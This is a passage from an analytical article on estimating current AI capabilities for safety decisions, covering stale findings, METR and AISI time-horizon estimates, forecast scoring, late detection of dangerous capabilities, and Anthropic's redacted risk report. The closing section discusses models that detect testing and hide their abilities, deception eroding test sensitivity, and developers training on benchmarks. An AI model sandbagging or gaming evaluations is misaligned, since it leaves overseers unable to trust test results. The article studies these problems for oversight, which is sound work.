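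View one would be weakened most, because a developer can't retest "the new version" when every conversation produces one. The developer would need a trigger for retesting based on how far the weights or behaviour had moved. The article proposes limits of this kind, along with logs of what the system has learned, but says none of its proposals is fully developed. If the developer tested constantly instead, the system could learn from the tests and get better at passing them.

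Frontier models had not reached this stage at scale by January 2026, and the article predicted that it was still fairly far off by the standards of AI forecasts. The possibility is a reason to design rules that could handle continuous change, but it doesn't explain any of the errors measured so far.

### How quickly findings about models expire

For decisions about AI in general, the largest source of error is usually the newer models released since the test. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) measured how long published claims about language models stay true. It repeated the set-ups of 50 widely cited findings on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, it compared the effect in these models with the effect in the original paper, on a scale where 1 is as strong as first reported and 0 is no effect, then fitted a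 trend against release date. A finding counted as expired if its trend was at 0.2 or below for September 2026.

By that standard, 22 of the findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight had persisted and three had become stronger. Most of the findings had weakened or expired within 15 months of publication. One finding from 2023 was that 55% of the references ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake. Recent models given the same prompts rarely invent a reference, though some still do.

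The study doesn't directly measure danger. Only widely cited findings were eligible, and developers have an obvious reason to fix a famous failure, such as miscounting the letters in a word. They have no similar reason to fix a model's failure to help with a weapon. Several findings concern flattery or bias, which can fade without the model becoming more capable. The 20 models also include small ones, while a government worried about attackers mostly needs to know about the strongest. Including small models may make the study understate the problem, because a weakness can disappear from the strongest models well before it fades across a mixed group.

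The findings that expired were mostly failures of capability, such as losing track of facts in a long text. Those that persisted or strengthened mostly concerned preferences and judgement, such as a model's tendency to favour its own answers when it acts as a judge. A safety test that finds a model unable to do something therefore produces the type of finding that has gone out of date fastest. Later models usually keep the abilities of earlier ones, so an old test result is much more reliable as evidence that a danger exists than as evidence that it doesn't.

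### Open-weight models

The frontier for a particular attacker also depends on which models that attacker can get. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed ones. The frontier on Epoch's index has recently risen by 14 points a year, so a six-month lag would put the best open model about 7 points below the best closed one.

A delay like this makes tests of closed models useful as a warning. If a closed model is found to be dangerous in January, officials can expect people to download a similar model later in the year, without the developer's safeguards. Restricting the closed model limits access to the dangerous capability until then at most.

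The warning time may be shorter than the lag. Anyone can build tools for an open model or fine-tune it, and Wei and colleagues' $36 experiment used one. On their challenges, the improvement equaled roughly eight months of progress by the conversion above, which would more than make up for a six-month lag behind a closed model as its developer first tested it. Users can improve the closed model too, so the enhanced open model would not necessarily catch up with the frontier, but it could still pass a threshold sooner than officials had expected.

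### Studies with human participants

Trials with people provide the most direct evidence about danger and take the longest. METR's trial of early-2025 coding tools, published in July 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The newest model they mainly used was about five months old at publication. A randomised laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, published in February 2026, found no significant difference between novices with AI and novices with only the internet in completing a set of biology tasks. Its models were about eight months old at publication.

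Both sets of models are much older now, and those in the biology trial came out about 18 months ago. At Epoch's recent rate, the frontier has since gained about 21 points, or roughly four doublings of the time horizon at the launch conversion. Neither trial was wrong about the tools it tested, and both reported clearly which period those tools came from. But anyone who cites the biology result today as evidence that AI gives novices little help in a laboratory is assuming that those gains made no difference.

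Academic publishing adds further delays. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audited 40 records of published research and estimated how old the tested models were on publication. The newest model in a preprint about finance exams was 21 days old, while the model in a journal article about tutoring was about 519 days old. A study of GPT-5 appeared about eight months after the tests, when the model was 274 days old. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes a study of the ethics of AI therapy that relied on models such as GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) criticises an April 2026 paper that drew conclusions about generative AI after testing only GPT-4o.

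Turner advises posting papers publicly before peer review. That would have saved months in the GPT-5 case, but it can't shorten a trial in which novices spend weeks learning to grow cells. The result for novices who had only the internet stays current longer than the result for the AI group, because the difficulty of laboratory work without AI changes slowly. A new trial could give novices current models and concentrate on the steps where the internet-only group failed, and a nowcaster could use the same failures to decide which benchmarks to weight most heavily.

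### What the sizes imply for each view

The evidence favours view one for decisions about a single frozen model that its developer has tested thoroughly. Better general scaffolds have added little to such models, and a margin equal to a few months of progress would probably cover that gain. The case for view one is much weaker for hacking, where a cheap, specialised improvement can be worth eight months of progress or more. It fails for decisions about the frontier, which advances even if the tested model stays the same. The six-month figures below come from the two doubling times AISI estimated.

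| What changes after the test | Size | Margin and retest | Spending curve | Nowcast | Rules without an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General scaffold | No clear gain for GPT-5 or Opus 4.5 | A small margin is probably enough | Stays roughly valid | Small correction | Little affected |
| Cheap, specialised work on a hacking agent | 58% to over 81% | Needs a large margin | Catches the part due to extra attempts | Needs its own term for enhancements | Monitoring can spot it, except with open weights |
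| Further training of the same model | 5% to 30% for GPT-4; first completion of Cooling Tower for Mythos Preview | Retest every important checkpoint | Needs a new curve | Treat it as a new model | Review before each wider release |
| Newer closed models, after six months | Time horizon 1.7 to 2.4 times as long | A margin on the old model doesn't help | Needs a new curve | Built for this case | Fixed thresholds need regular revision |
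| Open-weight models catching up | Some months behind | Gives a deadline for preparing | Shows what a download could do on a given budget | Track open models separately | Decide before the weights are public |
| Human trials ageing | Models five to eight months old on publication | Keep a negative result only with a wide margin | Doesn't measure people | Use as a rare, late reading | Presume danger where the trial is old |

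## How accurate current-capability estimates have been, and what they say about danger

Nowcasting is meant to update old test results to account for models released since. It helps only if the update is accurate and the capability it estimates is related to danger. No full nowcast has a track record yet, but METR and AISI have both published and later revised growth rates, and a few people made forecasts for dates that have now roughly arrived.

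### Twenty months of revisions

METR and AISI have each cut their estimate of the doubling time by roughly half. METR's first estimate, by Kwa and colleagues in March 2025, was about seven months. That August, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 135 days from METR's scores for the year to date. METR's newest update (Kinniment and colleagues, 20 November 2026) added much longer tasks and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. AISI cut its estimate for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7 in a single quarter.

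| Date of estimate | Who and what | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Kwa and colleagues, software, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3× |
| August 2025 | ryan_greenblatt, METR's scores for 2025 | 135 days | 6.5× |
| November 2025 | AISI, cyber | 8 months | 2.8× |
| February 2026 | AISI, cyber, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9× |
| May 2026 | AISI's reading of METR's software scores since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2× |
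| November 2026 | METR, software, longer tasks added | 3.6 months | 10× |

Someone correcting a year-old estimate would have multiplied it by 3.3 at the oldest METR rate and by 10 at the newest.

Part of the fall comes from the choice of period. The March 2025 estimate goes back to 2019, while AISI's February estimate starts with the first reasoning models. Estimates for a single year can also differ. Kwa and colleagues got about three months from the 2024 models alone, while ryan_greenblatt put 2024 at about 185 days, roughly twice as long.

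AISI checked its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check measures only how much the estimate depends on models already in the data. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both of AISI's trend lines. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even under the small token cap. In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. METR's November figure points towards a faster trend, at least in software.

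### Why one model's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours

A nowcast also needs a starting capability level, and estimates of levels have been less certain than estimates of growth rates. METR's central estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

If a model succeeds on half of all eight-hour tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% at eight hours and testers can see the crossing in their data. If the model succeeds on 80% of them and the suite has few longer tasks, the crossing lies somewhere beyond the data. Rearranging the formula for the curve gives

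h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where *p* is the success rate on tasks of length *t* and β is the steepness of the curve. With *p* at 80% and *t* at eight hours, the horizon is 20 hours if β is 1.5, 32 hours if β is 1, and 58 hours if β is 0.7. With *p* at 50%, it is eight hours whatever β is.

Luck also affects the horizon estimate more near the top of the suite. Suppose a suite has 20 eight-hour tasks and β is 1. Two extra successes raise a model's score from 10 to 12 and its estimated horizon from 8 hours to 12. If the model already had 16 successes, two more would raise the estimate from 32 hours to 72.

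METR's suite at the time had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that it calculates its intervals by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. Some samples will leave out most of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed. With few of those failures included, the estimated horizon is much longer, so the interval extends much further above 12 hours than below it.

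The curve fit can even lower a model's estimated time horizon when the model does better. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and those failures flattened its curve, so the curve crossed 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

Several other reasonable changes would also have lowered the estimate.

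| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake in the fit, March 2026 | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Using other plausible curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Treating no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Using only the private tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to just over 7 |
| Adjusting for noise in the human times | Opus 4.6 falls to about 7.6 hours, very uncertainly |

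METR thinks the drop on private tasks mostly shows how far a handful of tasks can move the result. A developer could also cause such a drop by training on the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks in question. ErnestScribbler found that correcting the estimates to count people who tried a task and failed raises horizons by 28% to 47%. In May, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it then had.

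### Scoring two forecasts

In February 2025, Govind Pimpale and co-authors published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which predicts agents' benchmark scores in two steps. The first step uses a straight line to predict a model's rating in public head-to-head chatbot comparisons from its release date, and the second uses an S-shaped curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. Many models have a rating but no benchmark score, so the first step has far more data than a direct forecast would. They chose this method after comparing six on past results from 38 models.

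For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, Pimpale and co-authors predicted that simple agents would reach 54% by the start of 2026 and the best agents 87%. Simple agents had passed 70% by then, while Anthropic had reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was at or near the top. The forecast was too low for simple agents and somewhat too high for the best ones. The forecasters had assumed that a good scaffold would keep improving scores a lot, which stopped being true for general agents. They had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because their method left out the gains from letting models compute for longer.

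In January, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The forecast was above the long-run trend because Cotra suspected that progress had sped up. In March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours. Faisal reports that in November recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours.

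| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome so far | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and co-authors, simple agents | 54% | Over 70% | Too low |
| Pimpale and co-authors, best agents | 87% | About 81% | Too high |
| Long-run trend, end of 2026 | Under 20 hours | About 40 hours | Low by a factor of more than 2 |
| Cotra, January | 24 hours | About 40 hours | Low by a factor of 1.7 |
| Cotra, March | Over 100 hours | About 40 hours | High by a factor of more than 2.5 |

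The January forecast did fairly well, though the outcome is at the edge of its range and another month of growth would put it slightly outside. The March revision moved in the right direction but went too far. Neither score is final, because the year isn't over and METR changed its suite in between. Cotra also predicted that METR would struggle to build tasks long enough to measure the outcome, which would make a result of 100 hours hard to recognise.

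The Opus 4.6 episode provides a small test of the nowcasting method. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5 hours, two and a half months of growth at ryan_greenblatt's 135-day rate, which was public by then, predicts 7.4 hours. If the prediction has a standard deviation of half a doubling and the measurement has one of nearly a full doubling, as METR's interval implies, the filter gives the new reading a weight of only 0.22. The resulting estimate is about 8 hours, close to two of METR's own alternative estimates. At the same growth rate, 8 hours becomes about 45 by the end of December. This is encouraging, but it is easy to choose a good starting assumption once the answer is known, and the seven-month rate would have given about 25 hours for the same date.

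### Which way the errors lean

Estimates of growth have mostly been too low. AISI raised its estimate of the growth rate for cyber capabilities, and the next models still exceeded it. METR's estimated growth rate has roughly doubled. But at least one forecast was too high: ryan_greenblatt saw a reasonable case for time horizons of about eight hours by August 2025, and GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

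Estimates of capability level, by contrast, seem to lean high. Most of the alternative analyses in METR's note shorten the time horizons of the newest models. METR's general explanation is that if estimates of how long tasks take humans are noisy, the tasks listed as longest will mostly be ones whose times were overestimated, and only the strongest models' horizons depend much on those tasks.

In Mankiw and Shapiro's terms, the levels look noisy, which supports shrinking an unusually high reading towards the trend, as the filter does. The growth rates fit neither of their categories well. If the revisions were pure news, nobody could have predicted their direction, but anyone who expected a second upward revision after the first would have been right. A likely cause is that analysts fitted one straight line to several years of data while progress was speeding up, which averages the old and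 new rates and so gives a figure below the new one.

The evidence for that pattern is thin. AISI and METR test many of the same models, so the table of revisions contains perhaps three independent changes. If either direction were equally likely, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. A forecaster who responds to the pattern by assuming ever-faster growth could repeat the mistake Cotra made in March. Giving recent models more weight and widening the error bars seems safer.

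The rate of progress may be changing again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's November assessment of Anthropic, in which METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 (interval about 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. If the true multiple is 1.3, the old trend lines need a modest correction, but if it is 3, they miss two-thirds of the growth in every month since the test.

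### Whether the units mean anything

Even an accurate estimate needs interpreting, and some critics think the units make that impossible. Gregory Lewis, one of the critics of time horizons whom Fithian cites, accepts that the usual scales mostly put models in the right order, but objects to the distances between them. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units like a thermometer's, where each extra degree is the same amount of extra heat.

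Benchmark scores don't show how many times better one model is than another, just as scoring 6 out of 10 on a maths test doesn't make someone 50% better at maths than a person who scored 4. The problem is less obvious with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which assumes the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark, apart from its position and slope. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that assumption makes a rise from 27% to 50% worth one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% worth two. Other curves could fit the data about as well and space the models differently.

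Lewis also suspects that the tests have changed along with the models. Benchmarks published since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test reasoning, which newer models are good at. METR's suite has a similar break between its very short tasks and its longer ones, and models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones at around the same time. The index and the time horizon both show an acceleration in 2024, possibly because both are distorted in the same way.

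A model's time horizon is measured in hours, but it doesn't seem to be proportional to capability. The time a person needs for a task seems to rise exponentially with the task's difficulty, so steady improvement would show up as exponential growth in the horizon. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the single update from Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

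*How to game the METR plot* goes further and argues that the steady doubling comes almost automatically from the logistic formula, because any new model that solves one more task will extend the line. This seems wrong. Fithian points out that release dates appear nowhere in the statistical model, so the regular growth over time is an empirical finding. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic trends on its data up to March 2025, and both fitted much worse than the exponential. Lewis's point still holds, because it is about what quantity is growing.

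The best answer to Lewis is that a decision about a threshold needs much less than a thermometer. If capability *C* is above the dangerous level *L*, then any relabelling of the scale that keeps the order, *g*, leaves

g(C) > g(L)

and the decision doesn't change. Officials need the right order, a threshold that someone has located on the same scale by testing real models against real dangers, and probabilities that are calibrated, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

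That answer is not quite complete, because a nowcast also adds drift. Adding 3.5 points for three months assumes that points near the threshold are about the same size as points in the range where the forecaster measured the drift. If the scale stretches or shrinks near the threshold, the estimate crosses it too late or too early. But the assumption only has to hold for the few months between a test and a decision. Lewis's objection is strong against extrapolating a trend for five years or calling one model twice as capable as another, but it is fairly weak against a three-month update, where a record of calibrated forecasts would answer it.

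### Tasks that need judgement

METR's time-horizon tasks are scored automatically, unlike most of what people do at work. METR (January 2026) pointed out that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, while most human projects lasting months require collaboration. None of the tasks involves a multi-turn conversation with a person, so even if a model had a three-year time horizon, it would be unclear whether it could replace someone on a three-year project.

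METR tried to fill part of this gap with its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests, both relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers judged useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so one would expect uneven results. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

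A nowcast should keep separate estimates for checkable work and for work that needs judgement. Averaging the two would understate the danger from hacking, where a computer can confirm success, and could overstate the danger from a plot that depends on choosing the right approach and noticing when it has failed. Models with poor judgement aren't necessarily harmless. METR found that models fell short on these tests in the same month that it reported AI was roughly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

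### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how their models do on the companies' own work, and the horizons are far shorter than those extrapolated from index scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates METR-style horizons from index scores and compares them with the companies' figures, all at an 80% success rate. For the same models, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For the frontier on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

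The comparison bases one estimate on another, because Naam had to convert index scores into horizons that METR had not measured. Naam also lists objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies and that some workplace tasks may be impossible.

Impossible tasks could greatly shorten a model's 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of the requests at a company can't succeed, because the data don't exist or the idea was wrong. To reach 80% overall, a model must then succeed on 94% of the rest, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If β is 1, its horizon is a quarter as long. If 19% of requests are impossible, the horizon shrinks to a twentieth, and if more than 20% are, no model can have an 80% horizon.

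Familiarity with the work could also explain part of the gap. METR times contractors who have never seen the project, and its own engineers were about ten times faster than contractors on tasks taken from METR's code. If OpenAI and Google measure a task by how long their own staff would need, they would count the same work as a much shorter task. Together, the two effects could explain a 33-fold gap even if METR's measurements are correct.

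If benchmark horizons were always 33 times as long as workplace ones, the gap would do little harm to a nowcast, because officials could set the threshold 33 times higher. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, a threshold that matched the danger in June will be too low by December, and the nowcast will raise false alarms. In a field where attackers choose their own targets, the nowcast could instead understate the danger, because a criminal can pick the tasks that models are best at, while a company has to do all its work, including the messy parts.

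### From a general index to cyber and biology

A comparison by AISI comes closest to testing whether measures of general capabilities track measures of dangerous capabilities. AISI's cyber time horizon doubled every 4.7 months, and METR's software time horizon doubled every 4.2 months. The similar rates are encouraging, but software engineering and hacking are closely related skills, and METR's suite includes some cyber tasks. A release decision also depends on what a particular model can do, and two measures that grow at the same average rate can still give conflicting results for that model.

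METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but with very different absolute time horizons, and it expects the horizons for all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. This suggests that a general index may indicate how fast capability is changing in a new field much better than it indicates the current level, so the threshold has to come from tests in that field.

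Biology seems to have nothing comparable. A convincing test would need a series of models, each with an index score and a result from the same laboratory trial. The published trial of novices covers only models from mid-2025, which amounts to a single data point and can't show a relationship. Even ten models would leave a lot of doubt. If the index correlated at 0.9 with their trial results, the 95% interval would run from about 0.62 to 0.98, so the index might explain anything from 39% to 95% of the variation. At present, a biological nowcast built on a general index rests mostly on the assumption that the index tracks trial results.

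### The record that would settle it

A forecaster could settle most of this by publishing probabilities before each important test and keeping score. Each forecast would name the model, the test, the scaffold, the token budget and the result that counts as crossing the threshold. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score,

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. A forecast of 17% scores 0.69 if the model does cross the threshold and 0.03 if it doesn't.

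A nowcast's score means little unless it is compared with the scores of simpler estimates. The nowcast should have to beat the last test result unadjusted, the last result plus average growth, and the guesses of a few informed people. The GDP nowcasts only slightly beat an assumption of average growth, which suggests that expectations should be modest. Cyber, biology and AI research would also need separate scores, because accuracy in one is little evidence of accuracy in the others.

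Calibration at low probabilities takes the longest to check. If the rule is to retest when the chance of danger reaches 5%, it matters whether forecasts of 5% come true 5% of the time or 10%. Telling those apart with reasonable confidence takes about 150 independent forecasts. Models released in the same season share training methods and often share errors, so they aren't fully independent, and a developer with a handful of major releases a year would need decades. Forecasters can collect evidence faster by pooling developers, predicting many intermediate results such as the next step completed on a cyber range, and rerunning their method on archived vintages. The archived runs can rule out bad methods, but the people designing them already know how 2026 turned out, so forecasts made in advance should count for more.

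## Whether a current estimate reaches a decision in time

Even an accurate nowcast makes no difference if the decision would be the same at any plausible estimate, or if the nowcast arrives after the decision. If either happens often, the money for nowcasting is better spent on larger margins or stronger safeguards.

### When a new estimate changes the decision

Under the rule from view four, a precaution is worth taking when the chance of danger exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If a precaution costs $100 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss, the threshold is 10%. The precaution is therefore worth taking under the invented nowcast of 17%, but not under the 7% estimate from drift alone.

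| Cost as a share of the loss | Old test, unadjusted (0.02%) | With drift (7%) | With the new signal (17%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Don't act | Act | Act |
| 10% | Don't act | Don't act | Act |
| 25% | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |

At a ratio of 1%, adding drift is enough to change the decision, and calculating drift requires only the elapsed time and a growth rate. At 25%, officials would not act on any of the three estimates. The new signal changes the decision only when the ratio is between 7% and 17%.

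The forecaster can calculate the value of a signal of this quality before it arrives. The signal has about a one-in-five chance of raising the estimate above 10%, and having it would save officials about $25 million on average, easily enough to pay for a few benchmarks. But if the loss and the cost of the precaution are both spread evenly over a year, a signal that arrives six months late is worth only half as much.

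Real officials rarely know the ratio this well, because nobody can say within a factor of ten what a biological attack would cost. If they can only place the ratio between 1% and 30%, updating the estimate from 7% to 17% does little to settle whether they should act. A newer estimate also changes nothing where officials have no legal power to act on it, and it comes too late to keep a model's weights private if the developer has already published them.

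### A model of late detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model in theory how a dangerous capability can go unnoticed. They place danger on a single scale and assign each level a test sensitivity, which is the rate at which tests for that level detect danger in a system that has reached it. The result of an evaluation is the highest level at which any test detects danger. In this model, tests for levels beyond the system's true ability always come back negative, so the result can be too low but never too high.

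If the sensitivity is constant at *k*, the chance that testers have not yet noticed a crossing is

e^(−*k* × *d*)

where *d* is how far the true level has risen past the threshold. The bias, which is the average shortfall of the estimate, soon settles at about 1/*k*. With a sensitivity of 2, the estimate runs about half a unit low, and testers notice 86% of crossings within one unit of further progress. With a sensitivity of 0.5, it runs two units low and they notice 39%.

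In the paper's illustration, danger rises by one unit per period to a maximum of 10, and the threshold is 5. The two sensitivities above reproduce the paper's results. A crossing of the threshold counts as missed if nobody has noticed it by the time danger reaches 10.

| Where testers look | Sensitive tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| At all levels | Almost none missed; 0.5 periods late | Just under 10% missed; 1.5 periods late |
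| Hardly at all above level 6 | About 10% missed; just under 0.5 periods late | 40% missed; 1.27 periods late |
| Hardly at all above level 6, with the threshold set higher still | Over 80% missed; about 1 period late | Over 80% missed; about 1 period late |

The average delays include only the crossings that somebody noticed. This is why the average for weak tests falls from 1.5 periods to 1.27 when testing gets worse, and a regulator who judged tests by how quickly they caught past crossings could be badly misled. METR's task suite before November 2026 somewhat resembled the second row because it had so few long tasks.

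Bova and colleagues also vary which danger levels testers focus on. If testers concentrate on levels above 6, they detect a crossing of the threshold at level 5 about one period later than they would with even coverage, and their estimate is far too low when the system reaches the threshold. If they spend a limited budget only on levels near the current frontier, their errors build up, because they use each underestimate to decide where to test next. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the frontier and more severe dangers. They add that starting late makes testing harder, since testers must build the same tests in less time and with less idea of how fast danger is rising.

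Competition makes this worse by shrinking the budget. In the simulation, developers pay for new tests generously at first, then cut back quickly as the rewards for releasing early grow. The early tests keep working for a while, so the bias falls and the testing looks successful. Then the systems outgrow those tests, and a large bias appears just past the threshold. Competition can also produce fewer and larger jumps in capability, so testers have fewer chances to learn how capability relates to danger.

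The simulation shows how such failures could happen, but not how common they are. Bova and colleagues looked at real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, and found it hard to infer test sensitivity from either. Their estimator also leaves out drift. A nowcaster would raise the estimate between tests and so could notice a crossing before a test did, at least while progress stayed on trend. The paper warns that anyone who relies too heavily on past trends will recognise a change of pace even later.

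### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed in July

A similar late detection may have happened at Anthropic in 2026. The company's August Risk Report covered the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. If the frontier time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's newest estimate suggests, it would have roughly doubled in those 16 weeks.

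In August, outsiders had less information than Anthropic did. The public report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied 1.97. A reader who needs to know whether the figure has reached 2 could draw very different conclusions from the two versions.

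METR had faced a similar problem with the previous report. Its review of that report, the February 2026 Risk Report, came out in May, after AISI had tested a stronger Anthropic model. METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, but judged the report's evidence inadequate. The survey of staff who used the model was small and coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR was persuaded partly by later evidence, including its own tests of the model. So Anthropic's conclusion held up, but readers who had only the report in February had no good reason to accept it.

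### What outside testers get to see

Outside testers depend on the goodwill of the companies they test. Axios reported that their test windows are shrinking, and it quotes Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, who attributes the short windows, capped access and expensive benchmarks to this dependence. He says that because companies give access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side."

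Tests before release also come too late for harm that starts inside a company, as the Hugging Face break-in did. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to start during training.

METR's assessment of how fast AI is accelerating research at Anthropic is the best example so far of what deeper access makes possible. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free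 tokens. METR published its findings a week after the work ended, so an outside group with enough access can produce an estimate that is nearly current.

METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

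That range is wide enough to reverse a decision. Suppose the old pace would have added 2 points in the three months since the invented test at 160, with the same variance as before. The chance of exceeding the threshold of 167 is then 4% with a multiple of 1.4, 9% with 1.9, and 30% with 2.9. Officials with a 10% ratio would act only in the last case.

Outsiders can't narrow the range themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, the company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

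A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not provide the unredacted report, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic has a reasonable argument that publishing a method that speeds up research could add to the danger METR was measuring, but this doesn't explain why the committee could not read the evidence in confidence.

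The secrecy predates this assessment. Anthropic credited an earlier jump in capability to human researchers rather than AI, in an explanation quoted by the forum analysis *Over eight months of progress in two*. It said its most direct evidence, interviews with those researchers, was also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly.

### Anthropic's disclosure measures

In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish some of the missing information, giving its own current figures for the three disclosure measures described in view three. One measure is the share of its AI research and development that AI leads, which Anthropic put at 26% for August, up from below 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported this in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* on 17 September, when the August figure was only weeks old.

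A nowcaster would want to know early about a rise that steep in six months. However, Anthropic's own models did the rating. Anthropic also expects the figures to shift if developers agree to slow down, so a change could reflect a new policy as well as new capability.

The outside evaluators whom Anthropic plans to embed will also monitor these figures. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the announcement on 12 September. Permanent access would solve the problem of short test windows at Anthropic, and evaluators already there might have questioned "not yet by a factor of 2" before publication. Permanent access would not address redaction unless the evaluators could also publish their findings.

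### Scores that models and developers can distort

Some models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. If a model hides an ability, its scores will be too low. In the invented example, suppose the new model scored 3 points below its true ability. Correcting for this would raise the estimate from 165.2 to 166.3 and the chance of danger from 17% to 36%. Officials with a ratio of 25% would then act, which they would not do at 17%. If stronger models hide more of their ability, the forecaster will also underestimate the rate of drift.

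Bova and colleagues think deception could make existing tests less sensitive over time, so that systems appear safer as they become more dangerous. The filter described in view three can't correct for this on its own because it assumes that errors are as likely to be high as low. More tests of the same kind would only narrow its error range around the wrong answer.

Developers can push scores up by training on benchmarks. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. A published index gives them another target. Tuning to benchmarks may also explain why METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it added other developers' models. METR suggests that either Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, or Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

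The motive could change if an index were used to decide which companies had to pause. A company close to the limit would then want a lower score, at least in official tests. A forecaster can't assume that these biases cancel out, because one comes from a model's behaviour and the other from its developer's incentives, and both can change with the next release.

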